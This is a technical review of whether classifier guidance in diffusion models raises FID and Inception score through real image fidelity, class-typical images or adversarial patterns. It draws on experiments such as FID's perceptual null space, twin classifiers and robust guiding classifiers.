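Spatial FID supports the fidelity explanation less than ordinary FID does. At 128 × 128, guidance halved FID from 5.91 to 2.97 but left spatial FID unchanged at 5.09. At 256 × 256, FID fell by more than half while spatial FID improved by only 13 per cent, although at 512 × 512 spatial FID fell from 10.19 to 6.57. At the two smaller sizes, a loss of variety may have cancelled out better layouts. But ordinary FID uses the features closest to Inception's class outputs, so at those sizes the gain appears mostly where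 class information is strongest. Either hidden class patterns in the images or a metric that favours class-typical images would produce that result.

The paper's best evidence against hidden pixel patterns comes from a two-stage experiment that Dhariwal and Nichol ran for a different purpose. One diffusion model made a 64 × 64 image, and a second enlarged it to 256 × 256. They guided only the first model.

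| Two-stage model, 256 × 256 | FID | Inception score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 7.49 | 127 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Guided small image | 3.94 | 216 | 0.83 | 0.53 |

An unguided model enlarges the guided 64 × 64 image to 16 times as many pixels and fills in all the fine detail. No classifier gradient acts in the last denoising steps of the enlargement, where a faint pattern would be most likely to survive, yet FID nearly halved. A pattern coarse enough to appear in the 64 × 64 image could still pass through, since the second model takes that image as its input. But fine patterns in the finished image are unlikely to explain most of the gain.

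### Where guided samples go in theory

Reweighting only approximates what the sampler does, and sometimes it predicts no effect. If two classes never overlap, the true class probability is exactly 1 for every image in the wanted class, and raising it to any power changes nothing. Yet *What does guidance do?* proves, for simple one-dimensional classes, that strong guidance still pushes nearly all samples towards the edge of the wanted class farthest from the other class. This happens because noise makes the classes overlap. For a noisy image, the class probability rises with distance from the other class, so its gradient points away from that class.

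Guidance can therefore reduce variety and favour extreme members of a class without any adversarial gradient, even when the classifier and the diffusion model are both exact. But an extreme member of a class isn't necessarily a more convincing picture, so this result explains the loss of diversity better than it does the gain in fidelity.

A real diffusion model only estimates the score, and strong guidance makes its errors more serious. A strongly guided sample overshoots the edge, enters a region where the model has seen few training examples, and then returns. An error there can stop it from returning. *What does guidance do?* constructs an example in which, for any amount of score error, a large enough w leaves nearly every sample outside the range of the data. In that example, the data end at 2 and the stray samples stop at ln(w)/32, so w has to exceed e⁶⁴, or about 6 × 10²⁷. The proof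 shows that guidance can fail this way, but not that it does at w = 1 or w = 10.

A small ImageNet test in the same paper gives a more practical range. The researchers guided Dhariwal and Nichol's unconditional 256 × 256 model and measured how far pixel values fell outside the valid range of 0 to 255. The images seemed best at w = 5, the largest strength they tried that kept all pixel values in range, and higher strengths produced visual oddities. In theory, this corresponds to w = 4 for a conditional model. The test was rough, with only 25 sampling steps, but its threshold is well above w = 1, where the conditional model reached its FID of 4.59. Samples are more likely to leave the data's range at w = 10, where the Inception score is still rising.

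Errors in the classifier's gradient also matter more as w grows. Sahu and colleagues derive an upper limit on how far these errors can shift the distribution of samples. The limit grows with w² and is divided by the class's frequency raised to the power w. With 1,000 equally common classes, dividing by that term makes the limit a million times larger at w = 2 and a trillion times larger at w = 4. The actual shift may be far smaller, but the limit is too loose to give a useful guarantee for strong guidance on ImageNet.

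Most of the newer theory concerns classifier-free guidance, which builds the guidance term from the diffusion model's own conditional and unconditional predictions. When those predictions are exact, Bayes' rule makes it identical to classifier guidance. In *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, Jiang and Ma (2026) derive an exact formula for the distribution that a deterministic guided sampler produces, which is the unguided distribution multiplied by a factor that accumulates along each sample's path. They design their guidance schedule to account for how score errors are amplified at low noise, in the late steps where adversarial patterns are also hardest to rule out.

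Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance* that the push towards the edge largely disappears in high dimensions. Early in sampling, guidance moves the image towards the wanted class faster. Once the image's class is settled, the conditional and unconditional scores agree and the guidance term vanishes. In their experiment with two Gaussian classes and w = 15, samples overshot the class average and lost variance in 2 dimensions, but showed practically no such effect in 200.

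That result can't fully explain what guidance does to images. If guidance left each class's distribution unchanged, recall would not have fallen from 0.63 to 0.52. The argument assumes well-separated classes, and many ImageNet classes, such as similar dog breeds, are not well separated. It also assumes exact scores, so it can't explain how guidance improves the output of an imperfect model.

Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, start from the fact that unconditional models make worse images than conditional ones. They represent a class as several clusters and the unconditional distribution as a single Gaussian, which lets them calculate the effect of guidance exactly. Guidance of strength w multiplies each cluster's distance from the overall average by w + 1, so at w = 2 a cluster 3 units from the average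 moves out to 9. It also makes samples more likely near one central image, the one the sampler produces when its starting noise is zero. The weighting that causes this concentration never becomes narrower than a single cluster, however large w is.

Stretching the clusters goes beyond reweighting, because it can produce images more extreme than any in the class. Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Angle Domain Guidance*, observed a similar effect in the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 3.5. Stronger guidance increased the magnitude of the model's internal image representations, and the pictures became oversaturated. People can see this exaggeration, unlike an adversarial pattern, but it doesn't improve fidelity.

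Pfrommer and colleagues also tested for loss of variety in a current text-to-image model, FLUX-Klein-9B. They chose prompts that produced two kinds of picture about equally often without guidance, such as a subject facing left or right, and generated 512 images per prompt at each guidance strength w. As w rose, the kind that matched the central image became more common, but the other did not disappear. A vision-language model sorted the pictures, so the result doesn't depend on Inception's features. The test is good evidence that guidance, at least in its classifier-free form, reduces real variety, but it did not measure whether the remaining pictures were more convincing.

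## The case that the metrics reward class-typical images

Guidance could improve both scores by making images more typical of their class, without adding hidden patterns or making any picture more convincing. For example, one photograph might show a corgi standing side-on in the middle of a lawn, and another a corgi lying half behind a sofa, next to a child and a lamp. Both are real photographs, so neither is more convincing, but an ImageNet classifier will usually give "corgi" a higher probability for the dog on the lawn. If the Inception score and FID improve when a set contains more pictures like the first, any method that steers images towards their class will do well on both metrics.

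Under both this explanation and the fidelity explanation, guidance favours clear examples of a class. The explanations differ on whether those examples are better pictures or only more typical ones. If they are only more typical, FID and Inception score should improve even when guidance uses no separate classifier, and the gain should shrink when people rate the images or when the metric uses a network that wasn't trained on the ImageNet classes.

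### The Inception score

For the Inception score, the argument follows from the formula. A class-conditional model makes roughly equal numbers of images for all 1,000 classes, so the average prediction p(y) stays close to even at any guidance strength. Guidance can then change the score mainly through the confidence of individual predictions. If p(y) is exactly even, the formula reduces to

IS = 1,000 / exp( average entropy of p(y|x) )

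Entropy measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability, and the exponential of entropy converts this to an effective number of classes. It is 4 for a prediction split evenly between four classes and 1 for a fully confident prediction. Dividing 1,000 by the Inception score therefore gives the effective number of classes over which Inception-v3 typically spreads its prediction.

| Images at 256 × 256 | Inception score | 1,000 / IS |
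|---|---|---|
| Dhariwal and Nichol, w = 0 | 101 | 9.9 |
| Dhariwal and Nichol, w = 1 | 187 | 5.4 |
| Dhariwal and Nichol, w = 10 | 284 | 3.5 |
| Real validation photographs | 232 | 4.3 |

This formula depends only on how concentrated the classifier's prediction is on one class, not on how the image looks. Ho and Salimans conclude that this is why Dhariwal and Nichol could use guidance to raise the score while reducing diversity.

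*Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports an Inception score of about 232 for real photographs. This is well short of the maximum because many photographs contain several objects, or show a dog whose breed is hard to tell. A generator that produced new images with exactly the variety of ImageNet would get about the same score. Between w = 0 and w = 1, guidance brings the score of Dhariwal and Nichol's model closer to 232. By w = 10 the score is above 232, and the excess can't mean that the images are closer to real ones.

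With guidance, newer models exceed the Inception score of real photographs by even more. *Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists published scores with and without guidance. One of the best diffusion models on the list, SiT-XL/2 with REPA-E, scores 219 without guidance, slightly below real photographs, and 303 with it. Guidance moves this model's score further from that of real photographs, although researchers report the higher score as better.

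Santurkar and colleagues' higher score, 331.9, is for training photographs at a different resolution. Inception-v3 was trained on those photographs, so it probably classifies them more confidently than new ones. Validation photographs are the fairer comparison for generated images.

Someone who kept only the clearest validation photographs of each class would get an Inception score above 232 without altering any of them, so a score above 232 is not evidence of an adversarial pattern either. It only shows that the Inception score keeps rising after images have become easier to classify than real ones.

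### What FID is sensitive to

As with reweighting, class-typical images can lower FID only if the unguided model's images are less typical than the real ones. Dhariwal and Nichol's unguided model meets that condition, with an Inception score of 101 against 232 for real images. The explanation also depends on FID being highly sensitive to class information, and the main evidence for that comes from Kynkäänniemi and colleagues.

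FID's features are only one linear layer away from the class outputs. A Fréchet distance computed from the class outputs instead correlated almost perfectly with ordinary FID across snapshots of a GAN in training. Inception-v3's training also rewarded only features that help to separate ImageNet classes, so FID can miss flaws that people notice.

"The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance" examines which parts of an image affect FID most. Because FID is defined only for large sets, the paper computes the feature statistics of 49,999 generated images, adds one more image, and calculates FID for the full 50,000. It then traces the gradient of that FID back to an 8 × 8 grid of activations inside Inception-v3, which gives a heatmap for the added image.

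For generated faces, the heatmaps mostly highlighted areas outside the face. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, so Inception-v3 assigns these images to classes such as "seat belt", "bow tie" and "mortarboard", and the highlighted area was usually where that object would be. For generated cats, the heatmaps mainly highlighted the cat, since ImageNet has several cat classes, though they also highlighted some background objects such as washbasins. To check the heatmaps, the researchers added noise to half of each face image. FID rose more when they chose the half that the heatmap marked as important than when they chose the other half.

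These heatmaps show that FID can depend on details that have little to do with the quality of a face. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues next measured how much someone could improve FID by exploiting this, which the heatmaps don't show.

### Lowering FID without changing a pixel

Their first method matched generated images to real ones using only each image's most probable class. They counted how many of 50,000 real images Inception-v3 assigned to each class, then drew generated images until each class had as many as in the real set, discarding any image whose class was already full. FID fell by 8 to 11 per cent on five image sets. The distance in the feature space of CLIP, which was not trained on ImageNet labels, fell by only 0.3 to 2.1 per cent.

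The second method was much more powerful. It started from 250,000 finished images made by StyleGAN2, a GAN, and chose 50,000 of them:

1. Compute the Inception-v3 features of every image.
2. Give each image a positive weight, and compute the weighted mean and covariance of the features.
3. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to lower the FID between the weighted set and the real images.
4. Draw 50,000 images, with replacement, using the weights as probabilities.

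The table gives the change in Fréchet distance in four feature spaces. ResNet-50 is another ImageNet classifier, and SwAV is a network that learned without class labels. (For dogs, which have fewer real photographs, the researchers used 25,000 candidates.)

| Image set | FID before and after | Inception-v3 (FID) | ResNet-50 | SwAV | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ faces | 5.30 → 1.78 | −66.4% | −37.0% | −12.7% | −4.3% |
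| LSUN cats | 8.25 → 3.05 | −63.0% | −41.8% | −9.4% | −10.7% |
| LSUN cars | 5.65 → 2.11 | −62.7% | −33.1% | −10.0% | −5.4% |
| LSUN places | 12.96 → 3.59 | −72.3% | −38.5% | −16.7% | −11.1% |
| AFHQ dogs | 10.25 → 5.92 | −42.2% | −17.1% | −5.8% | −4.9% |

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues saw no clear improvement in the images, although a 60 per cent improvement in FID would normally count as a breakthrough and be easy to see. The faces with the largest weights and those with the smallest contained realistic pictures and obvious failures in roughly equal proportions, so the method had not simply thrown out bad images. They call changes that move FID without perceptibly changing the results FID's *perceptual null space*. Kernel Inception Distance, another common metric, has much the same weakness. It compares the same features without fitting Gaussians, and it fell by 87.5 per cent on the faces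 although nobody had optimised it.

Further tests linked the effect to classes. Choosing the weights from class outputs instead of features still lowered FID on faces by 58 per cent. Matching only which classes ranked highest for each picture, without their probabilities, also produced most of the drop in FID once the match included enough classes. Matching classes from the middle of the ranking had much less effect.

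This procedure changes no pixels, so an adversarial pattern can't explain the better scores. The ResNet-50 column is the most relevant to guidance because it shows that images selected with one ImageNet classifier also scored much better on another, though they looked no better. A guiding classifier and Inception-v3 are also different networks with the same labels, so guidance could benefit from the same overlap.

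The size of that effect doesn't apply to guidance, however, because the weights were optimised to lower FID against real images, and guidance never computes FID. Matching the most probable class is closer to what guidance does, but it lowered FID by only about 10 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for Dhariwal and Nichol's guidance. Their unguided model may have had more class errors to correct, but the simpler experiment gives no reason to expect a gain that large from class matching alone.

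The claim that the pictures did not improve also has a weak point, because it rests on the researchers' own inspection and on the small changes in other feature spaces, mainly CLIP's. They concede that CLIP's distance may be less sensitive, so a 1 per cent fall could be meaningful. They point to a comparison in which that distance fell by about 40 per cent and the pictures were visibly better. This shows that CLIP's distance responds to large improvements, but it may still miss small ones.

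*Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) argues that training for recognition teaches a network to ignore changes in texture, sharpness and local coherence that people notice, since a blurred corgi must still be classified as a corgi. According to the paper, CLIP's features share this limitation with Inception-v3's. If so, the small change in CLIP's distance is weaker evidence against an improvement in the pictures than it seems. The paper's mathematical argument shows that processing an image can't add information about its quality, but not how much information is lost.

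### Pretrained discriminators

Selecting images by their FID is an artificial procedure. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also looked for a case in which ordinary training had the same effect, and found one in Projected FastGAN. Its discriminator takes features from EfficientNet, an ImageNet classifier, as input. The generator is therefore trained with gradients that have passed through that classifier.

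Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared Projected FastGAN with StyleGAN2 on faces when both had similar FID and recall. Projected FastGAN's faces were visibly more distorted. StyleGAN2 also scored better on the distance computed from CLIP features, in line with an earlier human preference study. They conclude that information about ImageNet classes leaked from the discriminator into the generator, which then reproduced the ImageNet-like details of the real photographs more closely than the faces.

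Classifier guidance uses a classifier's gradient to shape images that a related classifier will score. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suspect "similar interference" where an ImageNet classifier takes part in sampling, but they did not test it. Their example tunes a fast diffusion sampler by differentiating through a measure of sample quality, which is a more direct way to improve the score than classifier guidance.

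Their conclusions about FID are also milder than the 66 per cent figure might suggest. They consider FID highly reliable for following a single training run. They also say, based on conversations with people who had trained more than 10,000 generative models, that when adjusting a model's settings improves FID, the pictures usually improve too. They trust FID less for comparing very different architectures or training set-ups, especially when only one of the models uses ImageNet pretraining.

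Comparing classifier guidance at w = 1 and w = 2 changes only a setting in an otherwise identical system, so FID should be fairly reliable there. Comparing w = 0 with w = 1 adds an ImageNet classifier to one side only, which is the situation they warn about. The gain that Dhariwal and Nichol reported comes from this second kind of comparison.

### From faces to ImageNet

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues ran none of these experiments on ImageNet. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) treats their findings as a warning about image sets that differ greatly from ImageNet, such as faces. This reading makes sense, because whether Inception-v3 detects the right number of seat belts is weak evidence of the quality of a set of faces. But a class-conditional ImageNet model is supposed to match the classes, so if it is asked for a corgi and Inception-v3 classifies the result as a beagle, the image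 may well have failed.

This justifies some of FID's sensitivity to class information, but not necessarily all of it. Once a picture is recognisably a corgi, making its features more typical of corgis may change FID without making the picture more convincing. A badly drawn sofa behind the dog may hardly affect FID.

Researchers disagree about whether ImageNet pretraining counts as leakage when the GAN itself is trained on ImageNet. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025) labels models with pretrained discriminators "With ImageNet feature leakage", even in its comparisons on ImageNet. Lin and colleagues reject that label for a GAN trained on ImageNet. They also defend their own method, which trains a one-step generator with an added loss that raises an ImageNet classifier's log probability for the wanted class. This works like classifier guidance, but during training instead of sampling.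 The classifier loss alone lowered FID from 3.98 to 2.54.

They argue that the earlier finding concerned faces and other datasets outside ImageNet, and that they use their classifier only for guidance. Since classifier guidance is an established technique, and classifier-free guidance does the same thing with an implicit classifier, they see no additional advantage. This is a fair defence of comparing their model with other guided models, but it doesn't show whether guidance improves FID by exploiting the metric's classifier, because guidance could inflate the scores of all the models in that comparison. Their additional metrics, such as precision and recall, also use Inception-v3, because they come from Dhariwal and Nichol's evaluation code.

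A direct check is whether a gain in FID also appears in CLIP's feature space. *Revisiting Diffusion Models* (2025) makes this check for D2O-F, a one-step generator, because of the concern about pretrained discriminators. The table compares D2O-F with SiD, an earlier one-step generator.

| Image set | FID, SiD → D2O-F | CLIP distance, SiD → D2O-F |
|---|---|---|
| FFHQ faces | 1.55 → 0.83 | 0.80 → 0.81 |
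| CIFAR-10 | 1.92 → 1.56 | 0.65 → 0.66 |
| AFHQ animals | 1.62 → 1.24 | 0.32 → 0.18 |
| ImageNet | 1.52 → 1.13 | 0.75 → 0.51 |

On faces, FID fell by 46 per cent while the CLIP-based distance did not improve, as Kynkäänniemi and colleagues would expect. On ImageNet, FID fell by 26 per cent and the CLIP-based distance by 32 per cent. This is the best evidence that results on faces overstate the problem for ImageNet. But it compares two methods that differ in more than their discriminators, and neither the face comparison nor the ImageNet one isolates the effect of guidance.

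*Exploring and Exploiting Stability in Latent Flow Matching* (2026) also found that FID and CLIP's distance largely agreed on ImageNet. But that study varied how much of the training data a model learned from and did not put an ImageNet classifier into the generator. Its result suggests that FID is sound for ordinary comparisons on ImageNet, which Kynkäänniemi and colleagues did not dispute.

Pretrained features can still have a very large effect on ImageNet scores. In *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11* (2026), a generator's FID stayed above 8 when both its starting point and its discriminator came from a plain diffusion model. It reached 1.21 when the discriminator came from a model trained with REPA, which aligns a diffusion model's features with those of a pretrained vision network. But better features may also help a discriminator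 spot real flaws, so the drop could reflect better pictures, a closer match to the metric, or both.

### Typical of what?

FID rewards typical images only to the extent that they match its reference set. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* shows this by splitting FID into contributions from separate directions in Inception's feature space. It compares pictures from the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 with COCO, a collection of everyday scenes that often contain several objects. One direction, which ran from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of a single subject, accounted for 24 per cent of FID, and the generated pictures were too simple compared with those in COCO.

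ImageNet class outputs described that direction poorly. Their best sparse combination had a cosine similarity of only 0.16 with it, compared with 0.74 for a combination of photographic concepts such as simplicity and depth of field. Classes better described a direction that separated foods, but that direction accounted for only 2.5 per cent of FID. A large part of FID on COCO therefore comes from composition and can't be reduced to a few ImageNet classes.

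Stronger guidance made FID steadily worse on COCO, while scores from ImageReward, a model trained to predict human preferences, improved. If FID favoured images just because they are easy to classify, stronger guidance should have improved it too. Simple pictures with one clear subject probably score better on ImageNet because its photographs tend to look like that.

The choice of reference set can reverse an effect on FID. When the same researchers used more denoising steps, FID got worse against ImageNet but better against two sets of faces. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) found across six sets that FID follows precision more closely when the real images are concentrated, as faces are, and recall more closely when they are dispersed. ImageNet, with its thousand classes, is presumably dispersed. If so, FID should penalise the variety lost through guidance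 more heavily on ImageNet than on faces, which makes it harder to lower FID just by producing typical images.

The simplest version of the explanation is that guidance lowers FID by making generated images as typical of their class as real ones. That fits Dhariwal and Nichol's model at w = 1, but not SiT-XL/2 with REPA-E. Without guidance, that model's Inception score was already close to that of real photographs. Guidance moved the score much further from the real photographs' score, yet FID still fell from 1.69 to 1.12. For this model, the gain in FID must come from some other change in the features, which could reflect better pictures or lie in another part of FID's perceptual null space.

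## Do guided images satisfy only the classifier that guided them?

The adversarial explanation depends on patterns that affect both the guiding classifier and Inception-v3. One way to test whether guided images score well only with the classifier that guided them is to show them to a held-out evaluator, meaning a network or person that played no part in making or selecting them.

### A satisfied guiding classifier and worse scores

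Guidance can raise the guiding classifier's probability for a class while making the scores worse, as happened with Dhariwal and Nichol's unconditional model. The model doesn't take class labels as input, so only the guiding classifier steers it towards a requested class, such as corgi. Without guidance, a classifier gives a class picked at random from the 1,000 an average probability of 0.1 per cent, since its probabilities add up to one. Guidance at w = 1 raised the probability of the requested class to around 50 per cent, but the class wasn't visible in the images and almost every score got worse.

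| Unconditional model, 256 × 256 | FID | Spatial FID | Inception score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 26.21 | 6.35 | 39.7 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| w = 1 | 33.03 | 6.99 | 32.9 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| w = 10 | 12.00 | 10.40 | 95.4 | 0.76 | 0.44 |

At w = 1, guidance from an exact classifier would only have sorted the model's images by class. The set as a whole would have stayed about the same, and so would its scores. The actual scores got worse, which suggests that the guidance gradient was wrong in places.

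When w rose from 1 to 10, the guiding classifier's probability for the wanted class only doubled, to nearly 100 per cent, but the Inception score nearly tripled and FID fell by almost two thirds. The images also looked much more like the wanted class. The two scores improved when the class became visible in the images rather than when the guiding classifier first gave it a higher probability.

This refutes the simple idea that satisfying the guiding classifier is enough to raise the scores, but some of the effect may still have transferred to Inception-v3. Suppose Inception-v3 gives an image a probability of 0.6 for "beagle", and guidance adds a faint corgi pattern that it partly responds to. The prediction might shift to 0.45 for "beagle" and 0.2 for "corgi", which is less concentrated and lowers the Inception score. In a class-conditional model, which is where the disputed gain comes from,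 the image would already look like a corgi, so the same pattern would make the prediction more confident.

### A twin of the guiding classifier

In *Compress Guidance in Conditional Diffusion Sampling*, Dinh, Liu and Xu (2024) copied the guiding classifier's weights and trained the copy for another 10,000 steps with the same loss to make a near copy, or twin. They generated guided ImageNet images at 64 × 64 pixels and classified them with the guiding classifier, the twin and an ordinary ResNet-152. The table gives the percentage of images that each network assigned to the right class. Its last two columns are for two ways of guiding less often.

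| Classifier | Real photographs | Guided at every step | Guided in the first 50 steps only | Compress Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding classifier | 64.5 | 90.8 | 63.1 | 91.2 |
| Twin | 63.5 | 62.5 | 55.2 | 64.2 |
| ResNet-152 | – | 34.2 | 33.6 | 34.9 |

The guiding classifier's accuracy differs from the twin's by one point on real photographs but by 28 points on guided images. Guidance must therefore add something that depends on the guiding classifier's particular weights, and that classifier's accuracy greatly overstates how recognisable the images are. Dinh and colleagues call this *model-fitting*, because the pixels can fit the guiding classifier too closely, much as a network's weights can overfit its training data.

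They also followed the classification loss during sampling. The guiding classifier's loss settled within about 120 of the 250 steps, while the twin's stayed high until near the end. So for much of sampling, the unfinished image satisfied the guiding classifier but not its near copy. ResNet-152's loss also stayed high, but this is weak evidence because ordinary classifiers fail on noisy images. Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, trained a classifier on clean photographs of faces and found that, as noise was added, its accuracy fell to chance within the first quarter of the diffusion steps.

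Compared with real photographs, the guided images look less defective than the 28-point gap suggests. The twin recognises 62.5 per cent of guided images and 63.5 per cent of photographs. The unusual figure is the guiding classifier's 90.8 per cent on guided images, far above its 64.5 per cent on photographs. However, Dinh and colleagues do not state the noise level at which they tested the photographs. If the twin's 63.5 per cent is an average over noisy versions, it would do better on clean photographs, and its 62.5 per cent on finished guided images would be a real shortfall.

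ResNet-152's low score of 34.2 per cent is hard to interpret because there is no baseline on real photographs. The network normally takes much larger pictures, so it might also do poorly on real photographs shrunk to 64 × 64.

The twin has the guiding classifier's architecture, training data and starting weights, so a pattern that works on one should transfer to the other more easily than to Inception-v3. Whatever raises the guiding classifier's accuracy to 90.8 per cent, above the twin's 62.5, mostly fails to transfer even to the twin, so it is unlikely to explain much of the change in FID. But the adversarial explanation depends on patterns that do transfer, and the gap between the two accuracies doesn't measure those. Patterns that many ImageNet classifiers share would raise the twin's accuracy too. Without the twin's accuracy on unguided images, we can't tell how much of its 62.5 per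 cent comes from such patterns and how much from visible features of the class. Accuracy also ignores any rise in confidence once the right class comes first, which the Inception score reflects.

### Guiding less often

The column for guidance in only the first 50 of 250 steps helps show when model-fitting happens. Compared with guidance at every step, accuracy was 28 points lower for the guiding classifier, 7 lower for its twin and less than 1 lower for ResNet-152. So later guidance mostly adds or preserves features that only the guiding classifier responds to. This fits the suspicion that adversarial patterns enter late, when the image contains little noise. But this run also used less guidance in total, and its images may have been more varied and so harder to classify.

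Dinh and colleagues' remedy, Compress Guidance, computes the gradient at about 50 of the 250 steps. Because skipping steps alone made guidance too weak, it multiplies each gradient by the number of steps that gradient represents. It can also place more of the guided steps early in sampling. With w tuned to give about the same recall as ordinary guidance, the method raised the twin's accuracy by less than two points and narrowed the gap between the two classifiers from 28 points to 27. Its effect on FID was small too, except at 64 × 64.

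| Diffusion model | No guidance | Guided at every step | Compress Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional, 64 × 64 | 9.95 | 6.40 | 5.91 |
| Unconditional, 256 × 256 | 26.21 | 11.96 | 11.65 |
| Conditional, 64 × 64 | 2.07 | 2.47 | 1.82 |
| Conditional, 128 × 128 | 6.14 | 2.95 | 2.86 |
| Conditional, 256 × 256 | 10.94 | 4.58 | 4.52 |

These figures show that FID barely depends on using the guiding classifier at every step, but they can't show whether model-fitting inflates FID, because model-fitting hardly changed. In the third row, ordinary guidance worsened a good conditional model's FID. The same team had earlier reported a slight improvement for that model, to 2.02, so whether guidance helps depends on the settings. Either way, guidance improves FID little, if at all, when the unguided model already scores about 2.

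### Other classifiers at equal FID

The earlier work, *Rethinking Conditional Diffusion Sampling with Progressive Guidance* (Dinh, Liu and Xu, 2023), tried to change what the guiding classifier rewards. Ordinary guidance follows the gradient for one class, while progressive guidance follows a weighted mix of the gradients for all classes, with more weight on classes whose text descriptions resemble that of the wanted one. For a leopard, the weights start almost even, at 0.0022 for "leopard" and 0.0016 for "tiger". The weight on "leopard" rises to 0.36 halfway through sampling and 0.99 by the end. The reasoning is that fur and a cat's face will raise the classifier's output for "tiger" as well as "leopard", whereas a meaningless pattern specific to the leopard output won't.

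To measure the effect, they averaged the accuracy of seven ready-made ImageNet classifiers, including ResNets and DenseNets, none of which guided the sampling. They adjusted w to give the sets they compared nearly the same FID. EDS in the table is another modification of classifier guidance, which strengthens the gradient late in sampling.

| Conditional model, 256 × 256 | Mean accuracy of seven classifiers | FID |
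|---|---|---|
| Classifier guidance | 79.65 | 4.58 |
| With progressive guidance | 85.04 | 4.56 |
| Classifier guidance with EDS | 83.31 | 3.96 |
| With EDS and progressive guidance | 86.60 | 3.90 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 87.14 | 3.95 |

At 256 × 256 pixels, then, other classifiers recognise most images made with ordinary classifier guidance, so what the guiding classifier contributed was not specific to it. FID also did not reflect a five-point difference in how often other classifiers recognised the images. If patterns specific to the guiding classifier were what lowered FID, progressive guidance, which avoids them, should have struggled to reach the same FID, but it did not.

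Dinh and colleagues take the higher accuracy as a sign of fewer adversarial features, but it could also mean that the images were more typical of their class. They matched the sets on FID but not on recall, and in their main results at this size, progressive guidance raised the Inception score from 189 to 222 while recall fell from 0.52 to 0.49. All seven classifiers also learned the ImageNet labels, as Inception-v3 did, so either clearer objects or a pattern that transfers between classifiers could raise their accuracy.

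Some of the reported faults in ordinary guidance are visible without a classifier. Guided images of dogs too often showed them facing the camera, stretched out in front or standing on green grass. In the later work, guided images of goldfish were very orange and lacked other detail. These faults look more like exaggerated class-typical features than hidden patterns.

### When a classifier's gradient can be trusted

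Two classifiers with nearly equal accuracy can respond very differently to the same images, as they did in the twin experiment, partly because an accurate classifier can still have inaccurate gradients. Sahu and colleagues proved this with their rippled classifiers. In a 50-dimensional simulation, they raised the frequency of the ripple from 10 to 1,000 while reducing its height. The classifier's excess loss fell from about 0.02 to 0.002, but the squared error of its guidance gradient grew from about 4 to 300.

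This argument is stronger than the proof that Kawar and colleagues extended to noisy images. That proof adds the same arbitrary function of the image to all of a classifier's raw class outputs. The softmax cancels this shared term, so the class probabilities don't change, and neither does the gradient of the log probability, which guidance follows. The proof is correct about the gradients of raw outputs but has no consequence for classifier guidance. Sahu and colleagues' ripple does affect guidance because it changes the probabilities.

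Their theorem about smooth classifiers is only partly reassuring. They prove that its rate can't be improved in general, so halving the squared gradient error can require cutting the excess loss to a quarter. They also acknowledge that some of their smoothness conditions may not hold for typical deep networks, so we can't assume the theorem applies to Dhariwal and Nichol's guiding classifier.

Sahu and colleagues also tried this on handwritten digits. They trained two noise-aware classifiers that differed only in their activation functions, which were smooth in one and had kinks in the other. The classifiers had almost equal accuracy, at 86.7 and 86.1 per cent, and almost equal loss, but a held-out classifier recognised more of the digits made with the smooth one. This experiment isolates smoothness better than any of the ImageNet comparisons does, although small grey digits are very different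 from ImageNet images.

Training a classifier on noisy images is one way to steady its gradient. Vaeth and colleagues took the same face with the same noise at two neighbouring noise levels and measured how much the classifier's gradient changed relative to the change in the image. It changed far more for a classifier trained on clean images than for one trained on noisy images. Giving the clean-trained classifier the diffusion model's estimate of the finished picture made its gradient steadier, but still not as steady as the noise-trained classifier's. Averaging its gradients over many steps removed most of the remaining difference. However, a steady gradient can still favour the wrong features, and the guiding classifier in the twin experiment was trained on noisy images.

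### Guiding with a robust classifier

If ordinary guidance gets its FID gain from patterns that people can't see, the gain should shrink when the guiding classifier's gradient contains fewer of them. Kawar and colleagues' work from 2022 comes close to a test of this. They kept Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier architecture and trained it from scratch on adversarial examples:

1. Take a training photograph and add noise at a random level.
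2. Follow the classifier's gradient away from the right answer for up to seven steps, keeping the total change small, and stop as soon as the classifier gets the image wrong.
3. Train the classifier to give the altered image its true label.

Stopping early matters because a very noisy image with a full attack on top would be too hard for an untrained classifier.

Adversarial training penalizes steep gradients along faint patterns, because a small change of length r to the image can raise the classifier's loss by about r times the length of the gradient. The classifier gets a lower loss by relying on features that a small change can't erase, such as the shape of an ear, and following its gradient then tends to alter those features. Ordinary training has no such penalty, and *Enhancing Consistency-Based Image Generation via Adversarialy-Trained Classification and Energy-Based Discrimination*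 (2024) describes an ordinary classifier's gradients as "perceptually meaningless noise", even when the classifier performs very well. According to earlier work that Kawar and colleagues cite, training on noisy images has a similar but weaker effect than adversarial training, so the usual guiding classifier falls between an ordinary classifier and an adversarially trained one.

They then guided the same conditional diffusion model with each classifier, at the strength that gave each its best FID.

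| Conditional model, 128 × 128 | w | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0 | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary guiding classifier | 0.5 | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Robust guiding classifier | 1 | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

Guidance with the robust classifier lowered FID by 3.06, compared with 2.94 for the ordinary one. This is good evidence that most of the FID gain doesn't require patterns that people can't see.

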